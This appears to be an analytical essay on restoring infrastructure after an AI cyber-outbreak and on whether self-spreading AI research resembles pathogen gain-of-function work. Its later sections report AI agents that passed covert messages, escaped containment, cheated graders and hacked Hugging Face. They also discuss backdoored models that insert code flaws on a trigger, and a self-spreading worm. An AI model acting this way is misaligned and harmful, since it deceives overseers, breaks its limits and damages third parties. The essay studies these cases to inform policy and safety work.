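The sequence above assumes there is electricity, which a national outbreak might cut off. The industries that would have to restore service depend on each other. Telephone exchanges and mobile masts need electricity, and many masts have batteries for only a few hours. Power companies need communications to control distant equipment and direct repair crews. Diesel generators can supply power until they run out of fuel, but fuel deliveries need working pumps, payment systems and phones.

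CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a short paper by Andrew Faulhaber, counts more than 7,000 power plants on three separate grids in the continental United States and notes that telecoms, finance, health care and transport all rely heavily on them. Power companies also depend on telecoms, and the July guide tells them and other operators to treat every service from a telecoms carrier as "untrusted and potentially hostile" and encrypt whatever passes over it. Encryption protects messages from tampering but doesn't help if the line is dead, so the guide also calls for an emergency plan for losing the connection.

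Engineers call restarting a grid from nothing a black start. Most large power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls, so they can't start without a working grid. A few can, mainly hydroelectric plants and stations with diesel generators or batteries. Engineers start one of these and use it to power a line to a larger station, which then starts too. They have to reconnect customers in blocks, because supply and demand must match almost exactly at every moment. Too much demand at once slows the generators, and safety equipment disconnects them. Restarting the grid this way creates small islands of power, which engineers match to one another and join.

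Spain and Portugal had to restart their power grids after the blackout of 28 April 2025, which was not a cyberattack. The power failed at 12:33. Portugal's high-voltage network was working again soon after midnight and Spain's by about four in the morning, less than 16 hours after the failure. Both countries had help from hydroelectric plants and from the grids of France and Morocco, which were still running. Great Britain would have to do more of this alone. By the end of 2026, its grid operator must be able to restore 60% of electricity demand in each region within a day and all of it within five days.

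Those times apply when engineers can trust their controls. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within about six hours by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. They could do this because the old manual switches still worked and people remembered how to use them. A more automated grid might take longer to restore, and if a worm were still in a grid's control system during the restart, crews might have to stop and start again.

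Computer networks also have circular dependencies. In October 2021 a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. The tools engineers needed to fix the fault relied on the same network, so the company had to send people to the data centres, where strict security slowed them down. Engineers then restored services gradually, because a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded the computers and their power supply.

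### A room to meet in

Faulhaber's main proposal for addressing these problems is a physical operations centre for the Cyber Unified Coordination Group, the informal forum through which American agencies would coordinate after a major attack. CISA, the energy department, the FBI, the military, intelligence agencies and local governments would sit together there, so that they could work even if digital communications failed. The centre would also manage the rebuilding of networks. CISA would get more authority, because it is currently the national coordinator but has no clear power to direct other agencies.

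A room costs little and solves a real problem for the people in it, but it does less for a water company in Ohio that has lost its phones. Private companies own most of the infrastructure, and they don't have to cooperate unless certain regulations, contracts or emergency powers require it. Faulhaber proposes joint exercises, funding and better sharing of information about threats, all of which need years of preparation. The centre would need a way to reach those companies without the public network, such as radio or couriers, and would need to know in advance whom to contact. He says that reliable communication matters but doesn't design the system. His paper also concerns a deliberate attack, so it offers little guidance on when a cleaned network is safe to reconnect.

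### The World Economic Forum figures

In the article on the World Economic Forum's website, Davis estimated that a day without the internet would cost the world more than $50 billion, and that a 21-day "cyber lockdown" could cost over $1 trillion. The daily figure is about a fifth of world output in 2019, which was about $240 billion a day. That is believable, since Britain's output in April 2020, under its strictest lockdown, was about a quarter below its February level. But the figure comes from a calculator that the monitoring group NetBlocks built for internet cuts in single countries, and nobody has been able to check it against a global cut.

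Multiplying by 21 is harder to defend, because the daily cost would not stay the same. People can make up much of the first day's lost buying and building later in the week. But after three weeks, unpaid wages, empty shops and failed suppliers would make each day worse than the one before. The total could be well above or below a trillion dollars.

Davis also writes that the economic damage would equal or exceed that of Covid-19, but his own numbers don't support this. World output in 2020 was roughly $5 trillion lower than economists had forecast before the pandemic, and at $50 billion a day a shutdown would have to last about 100 days to match it. His figures do imply a daily loss more than three times the average for 2020.

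Davis's estimate for broken devices is too low. He supposes that 5% of the world's connected devices, or 71 million, would never work again, which implies a total of 1.42 billion. But the app in his own outbreak scenario has two billion users. Bill Woodcock's count of Android and Windows devices from the same year, nearly 1.6 billion, also exceeds Davis's total, and it excludes iPhones, routers and cameras.

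Factories were making about 1.6 billion phones and PCs a year, so 71 million is about 16 days' output. Manufacturers would hardly need to raise production to replace that many, though Davis thought they could not raise it quickly enough. His worry would be justified if the true total were 20 billion devices, because 5% would then be a billion. That total is nearer to common estimates once cameras, sensors and appliances are included. His worry would also be justified for specialised equipment that few factories make, or if the factories were offline. He rightly points out that manufacturing is concentrated, with China making 90% of the world's phones and computers in 2018.

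### Compared with the Covid lockdowns

At the height of the first wave, more than two billion people were under some form of lockdown, and 91% of the world's population lived in countries with border controls or travel restrictions, by Davis's count. Those lockdowns lasted weeks or months, partly because the internet made them bearable. Office staff worked from home, children had lessons on screens, and people shopped online. A network shutdown would take away these substitutes. People would still be able to meet in person, which was what they missed most in 2020, but many would be unable to work, pay for things or call a doctor.

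A network shutdown would also put different people out of work. In 2020 waiters and shop assistants lost work while programmers carried on at home. Programmers would have to stop in the first days of a shutdown, but bricklayers could keep working, at least until payroll and deliveries failed. Governments in 2020 could help by sending money electronically. Britain spent about £70 billion on furloughed workers' wages, through an online system that employers could use within weeks. Officials planning a shutdown would need a way to pay people offline, and enough cash to do it.

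Davis recommends plans for "digital roll back", the ability to do things the old way for a while, but he doubts that this would always be possible. He asks whether Norway, which has moved its national radio stations from FM to digital transmission, could go back in an emergency. Maersk could still move most of its cargo because enough employees knew how to do the work on paper, but that kind of knowledge disappears as people retire.

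Cutting off a network would also require compliance from far fewer people than a Covid lockdown, which asked millions to change their behaviour every day. Most people in Britain broadly kept to the general rules, but in surveys up to January 2021 only about 43% of those with symptoms said they had isolated fully. Those who had not often had to work or care for someone. A government can cut off a network if a few operators obey, without the public's cooperation. In Egypt, nearly all internet providers complied within an hour. But the protests kept growing, some people got online by dialling foreign numbers with old modems, and the president resigned nine days after the internet came back.

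A voluntary shutdown, with each business disconnecting itself, would be closer to the response to Covid. Each company would benefit if the others went offline but would lose money by going offline itself, so many would be tempted to wait or to reconnect early. Jason Healey's doubt that people would accept strict rules to protect their hard drives applies most strongly here. Participants in RAND's exercises also worried that the public would panic and that people would act against the AI on their own. Support would probably depend on whether people could see the danger, as they could in 2020 when hospitals filled. But a shutdown early enough to work would start before most people had noticed anything wrong with their computers.

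## Whether building self-spreading AI is gain-of-function research

If a shutdown would be as costly and uncertain as it looks, preventing an outbreak matters more than ending one. An outbreak could start in a laboratory that builds self-spreading AI to study it. Virologists have argued since 2011 about similar research on pathogens, called gain-of-function research, and the United States has rewritten its rules for it several times.

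### The bird-flu experiments and the rules that followed

In the early 2000s, H5N1 bird flu killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States each created a version that spread more easily between mammals, using ferrets as stand-ins for people. They were looking for genetic markers that health officials could watch for in wild viruses, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier describing his result as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

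An American advisory board on biosecurity recommended removing key details from both papers so that nobody could repeat the experiments to do harm. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results on these grounds once researchers had submitted them. The board later accepted revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. In January of that year, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* records that the pause lasted a year.

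In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or do more harm. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review framework for pathogens that researchers had enhanced and that could probably spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* notes that pathogens found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were.

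In May 2024 the White House extended special review to more experiments, though the new rules were narrower than those proposed the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's policy, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he would give the new policy an A minus.

A year later President Trump signed an executive order to stop federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and replace the 2024 rules. WBHM's *Trump restricts funding for ‘gain-of-function’ research* quoted a White House official as saying that many people believed such research was a key cause of the Covid pandemic. The origin of the pandemic is still disputed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ended its support for such projects in countries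 of concern and suspended the rest, according to the University of Maine's *Research Compliance*. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, in 科技导报 (2026), reported that the NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines for replacement rules had passed and none had been issued.

The replacement came in July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work with biological agents if the work could seriously harm society and "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more transmissible, changing which hosts it can infect, weakening vaccines or treatments, and recreating an extinct pathogen. An independent board must review projects that might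 produce such an outcome. Researchers who produce one unexpectedly must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

What the ban means in practice depends on instructions from each funding agency. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue these in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects NIH has flagged stay paused until it sets its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of notices with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for NIH's guidance.

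After fifteen years, the government still has trouble defining which experiments it wants to restrict. The day after the policy's release, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories were so broad that stopping the research would impede the response to future outbreaks (ASM 2026). Lipsitch, who wanted stricter controls, thought agencies could apply the policy in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

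### Once in a thousand years or once in 33 billion

Much of the argument depends on how likely a laboratory is to start a pandemic. In *Moratorium on research intended to create novel potential pandemic pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) wanted to stop the experiments until there was a rigorous, objective risk assessment. Their own estimate multiplies two probabilities. The first is the chance of a staff infection, which is 0.2% per laboratory-year, based on four infections reported over 2,044 laboratory-years in American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. The second is the chance that one infection would lead to uncontrolled spread, which they put at between 5% and 60%.

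Multiplying these gives a 0.01% to 0.12% risk of a pandemic per laboratory-year. If ten laboratories did this work for ten years, the chance of causing a pandemic would be between 1% and 11%.

Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that these figures ignored the precautions in his own laboratory, to which ten people had access. He calculated that a staff member there would become infected and infect someone else "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years", and called the risk negligible because the earth is only about five billion years old. His figures imply a risk about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The table breaks that ratio down by assumption and lists the objections to each from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

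| Fouchier's assumption | Cuts the risk by a factor of | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Only infections with viruses count, and the American records show none | 14 | With no cases in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could still be 0.15% |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs make infection less likely | 10 | No data support the number |
| Staff are vaccinated | 3 | For many pathogens, the accident records already reflect vaccinated staff |
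| Staff take antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | The records often reflect prompt treatment too, and the drugs may fail against a new strain |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more realistic, and only if somebody notices the infection |
| Exposed staff go into quarantine | 100 | No data support the number, and it also depends on noticing |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 | The purpose of using ferrets was to learn about people |

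Two assumptions about what happens after an infection together account for a factor of 10,000. The quarantine assumption holds only if the laboratory notices at least 99% of infections in time. If it misses one in ten, quarantine can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of ten, even if everyone obeys it strictly.

Multiplying all seven factors also assumes that one mistake won't defeat several precautions at once. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed three incidents in which staff had moved dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they thought it was harmless or didn't know what it contained. The people who received it had no reason to wear protective equipment, take drugs or go into quarantine. If a mistake like this in Fouchier's laboratory caused an outbreak even once in a million years, that risk alone would exceed the total he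 calculated.

Fouchier had some good points. His laboratory was safer than an average one, and no one had recorded an infection during a decade of such studies. He also noted that natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a risk assessment should account for the extra precautions, but wanted impartial assessors to decide how much difference they made. Their range is wide, but it is far easier to defend than a figure in billions of years, because no laboratory has been running long enough to justify that much confidence.

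They also pointed out that arguing the experiments are safe weakens the case for their benefits. If viruses adapted to ferrets are often harmless to people, mutations found in ferrets are a poor guide to which wild viruses are dangerous. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) adds a test from the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments. Under this test, research that risks human life should go ahead only if its benefits are large enough and no safer method can provide them.

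### Who compares AI research with this

In *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (Washington Examiner, August 2026), Joe Borelli, a consultant and former New York City politician, thought AI developers were pushing the limits of a technology without knowing where it would lead, much as virologists had. He described the Hugging Face break-in as AI's version of a lab leak. But he opposed a ban on funding AI like the government's ban on funding gain-of-function research. He preferred compulsory reporting of incidents and some way of setting speed limits.

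Borelli was writing about AI development in general. A closer precedent is a debate that began in 2023, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic proposed building "model organisms" of misalignment, named after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use to study disease. They planned to deliberately train AI models to deceive people or pursue the wrong goals, to find out how such behaviour arises and whether it can be removed. In one experiment, published in January 2024, researchers trained models to write safe code if the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws if it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

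Building self-spreading AI resembles gain-of-function research in that both kinds of researcher create the thing they fear. The usual defence of model organisms, which are AI models deliberately trained to have bad tendencies, is that they are too weak to do much harm if they get out. This training also changes what a model tends to do more than what it is able to do. In a worm experiment, the concern is instead the model's ability to spread. The model may have no bad tendencies, because the researchers simply tell it to spread.

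### Added abilities and new knowledge

The ferret experiments gave a virus an ability it didn't have in nature. Whether AI researchers do the same depends on the experiment. Palisade Research and the UK AI Security Institute mostly measured what existing models could do when told to copy themselves. They can fairly argue that the ability already existed in products anybody could buy or download, and would have existed even if nobody had measured it.

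This defence works less well for the Toronto worm. Guan and colleagues also used an existing model, but they built software around it that gave it a memory, tools and a way to plan. No program like that had existed before, at least in public. The model could not spread on its own, so they did add a capability, even though each part was ordinary.

The largest gains have come from commercial training rather than from either kind of test. Palisade's success rate rose steeply within a year because companies released better models. Companies train models to be better programmers and assistants, which also makes them better at hacking. If gain of function means giving new abilities to something dangerous, most of it in AI happens during this training. In biology, by contrast, researchers don't accidentally make flu more transmissible while trying to develop a better cold remedy.

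The Toronto group tested a claim that policy already relied on, that small free models were too weak to pose a serious threat, and found that one could run a worm. Its findings on the worm's speed and traces are in some ways more directly useful than the ferret results, because a test network runs the same operating systems as a real one, while a ferret is only a rough substitute for a person. This test network had no defenders, however.

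Lipsitch and Galvani's test is harder to pass. Most of the advice that follows from the worm experiment, such as installing patches quickly and dividing networks, was already standard. Researchers could also have tested the steps separately, as the UK institute did, without building anything that could spread. But that method can't show whether a system that performs each step will manage the whole chain, which was the main point in dispute. The experiment probably passes for this one question, but a second team would have much less justification for building a faster worm to make the same point.

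### How it could get out

A virus usually leaves a laboratory by infecting someone who feels well for a few days and goes home. A computer worm cannot infect people, and a program on a machine with no outside connection cannot spread to other machines. Guan and colleagues ran their prototype only in a virtual network that blocked incoming and outgoing traffic.

Isolation of this kind is cheaper and more complete than anything available to Fouchier. It can still fail through human error, such as connecting the wrong cable or copying files to a laptop. Theft is a bigger problem for software than for viruses. A thief who copies a program leaves the original in place, so the laboratory may never find out, and the copy, unlike a virus sample, doesn't need to be kept cold or alive.

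An AI agent may also look for gaps in its containment if getting out helps with its task, as OpenAI's agents did in July, whereas Fouchier's virus could not. A laboratory has to plan for this, and it can't rely on containment that has worked before as much as a virologist can, because the next model may be better at finding a way out. The Toronto group's small model was probably not capable of this, but the same set-up with one of today's best models would need a new safety assessment.

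### What publication gives away

The 2011 dispute concerned a list of mutations and the method that produced them. Anyone misusing this information would still have needed a laboratory, materials and skill. David Manheim, who heads a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, similarly said of AI-designed viruses in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* that AI can't get around the need for physical checks. A worm's published code, however, could be a weapon that is ready to run, so releasing it would be closer to mailing out vials of a virus than to publishing a paper about one.

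The Toronto group withheld its code, the name of the AI model, the structure of the agent's reasoning and details of its tools. Guan and colleagues say they changed the paper substantially before publication to remove details that would help an attacker. They consulted Canadian security and defence authorities about how to disclose the work, and are setting up a process with their university for vetted researchers to request access.

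They said they published because criminals and governments were probably working on the same thing, so "not disclosing these findings would be unethical." This is a reasonable argument for warning people, but it supports a short public notice about as well as it supports a research paper. The paper is justified only if it persuades specialists, who would not have believed a bare assertion. The omissions make that harder, because without the model's name, nobody outside can check how much of the result was due to the model and how much to the software around it.

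Palisade, by contrast, named the models it tested and gave their success rates, which makes its results much easier to compare and check but also lets readers see which models did best. Anthropic published the sizes of its small models, named GLM-5.2 among those that completed its simplified tests, and combined its forecast with advice on defence.

| | Made public | Held back or left out | Reason given |
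|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | Success rates, speed, traces that defenders can look for | Code, the model's name, parts of the agent's design | Let defenders prepare without giving attackers a blueprint |
| Palisade | Success rates for named models | The targets were deliberately weak test machines, not real systems | Document self-replication by hacking |
| Anthropic | Results by model size, a forecast | No demonstration outside simplified tests | Prepare defenders for small replicators |

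All three teams decided for themselves what to publish, although the Toronto group took official advice first. In 2011 an outside board reviewed the flu papers and advised against publishing them in full, but AI has no such board. Withholding details also protects less in AI than it did in virology, because the main component, an open-weight model, is already on thousands of computers. It may still delay imitators, which helps if defenders use the time.

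Secrecy also hurts defenders. During the July break-in, Hugging Face ran a Chinese model on its own machines to help fight the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison, writing the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility, thought the episode made the strongest case yet that unequal access to AI models was making software harder to secure (Willison 2026). His argument about access to models doesn't extend to publishing a working worm.

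### The laboratory accident of July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, using versions with fewer safeguards than the ones its customers use. It wasn't trying to build anything that spreads. The incident resembles a laboratory accident, including in the warnings that came before it.

The agents, many copies of the same few models, were supposed to work separately and mostly without internet access. During training in May, some found a way to leave messages for one another, and then a way to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw signs of both in late May, but that the leaders who handled a later outage didn't understand their significance. The agents caused that outage on 4 July by overloading an internal service. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and rebuilt the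 service, which also happened to erase the messages. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI believed the matter was settled and resumed work. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to leave messages and reach the internet.

About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A fault in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but thought an automated grader would check their methods. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's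 version of the grader did not check their methods.

According to OpenAI, the agents reached Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) gives 9 July, which is when OpenAI says an agent got into a customer's application at another company, Modal. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, after agents had also gained control of one of its research clusters, and the company connected the two events the next day.

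A laboratory would face hard questions if its virus had been loose for eight days and it had heard nothing until after the victims went public. OpenAI accepts that several of these questions apply to it. It found that training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, that agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and that they trusted instructions from one another too easily. It had also run these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers or the system that monitors models' written reasoning. In later experiments, the customer set-up made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

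That figure looks like one of Fouchier's factors and has the same weakness. The safeguards' reductions in risk might have multiplied if the safeguards had been on, but one decision, to treat an internal test differently from a product, turned them off together.

OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and paused part of its training of new models. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring for training and tests that involve its more capable models and software tools, and it has written clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. A biosafety officer would also recommend better barriers, alarms and a clear chain of command. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, which has no equivalent in virology because a pathogen can't be trained to stay contained.

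The outside review was more independent than most in the industry, but it was narrow. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited their review mainly to events from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted. That left out most of the earlier warnings, the later attack on OpenAI itself and the planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting reviewers in future affected some of the wording.

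Opinions differ on how much OpenAI learned. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary, calls the company's remedies good but complains that it treats the problem as mostly "prosaic". In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators considers the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. METR has since asked for independent investigations of the worst incidents across the industry. It has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

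Lipsitch and Inglesby used four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years to estimate the risk of accidents in virology laboratories. The 44 AI cases can't yet support a similar estimate, because they mix trivial cases with serious ones and nobody has counted how many tests took place without trouble. Even with that count, the estimate would go out of date with each new generation of models.

The July incident was also a less frightening kind of accident than a virus escape, because the models kept running on OpenAI's computers and the company could stop the agents by ending the test runs. Closing a laboratory does not stop a transmissible flu virus once it has infected people outside.

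### Rules for AI research

The July 2026 policy on pathogens covers biological agents, so it doesn't apply to a computer worm. It also generally doesn't cover purely computational research, even research that designs new organisms. The White House will convene a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported.

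The two sets of rules are most alike in requiring accidents to be reported. American institutions with NIH support must report significant accidents in genetic research within 30 days, and possible exposures in the highest-containment laboratories immediately, according to a summary from NIH (2026). The public can request the reports. In August NIH proposed extending these rules to research with natural pathogens. For AI, a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the Hugging Face break-in, in which nobody was hurt, might not qualify. The European Union's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents but exempts models developed solely for scientific research, whereas pathogen rules are strictest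 in the laboratory.

No comparable rule requires anyone to get approval before building a self-spreading AI on a test network. University ethics boards mostly exist to protect human subjects, and testing a worm on virtual machines involves none. Laws against hacking apply once a program reaches somebody else's computer, which is too late to prevent an accident.

Copying the pathogen rules for AI would be difficult in practice because the rules work mainly by withholding federal money. Universities depend heavily on that money, but Anthropic and OpenAI pay for their own research. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would take new legislation even for pathogens. Money also isn't always decisive, since a former senior health official in the Trump administration told Axios that the number of laboratories doing gain-of-function research had gone up despite the political backlash.

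Defining the research to be regulated would be harder still. If a government replaced "biological agent" with "AI system" in the July policy, the policy would clearly cover the Toronto worm, which spreads and can infect many kinds of machine. It would also cover much ordinary commercial training, and therefore most of the industry, because any run that makes a model much better at programming has a substantial risk of making it better at breaking into computers. A rule limited to research that deliberately builds something self-spreading would cover the Toronto group, which published its precautions and had no accident, but not the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.
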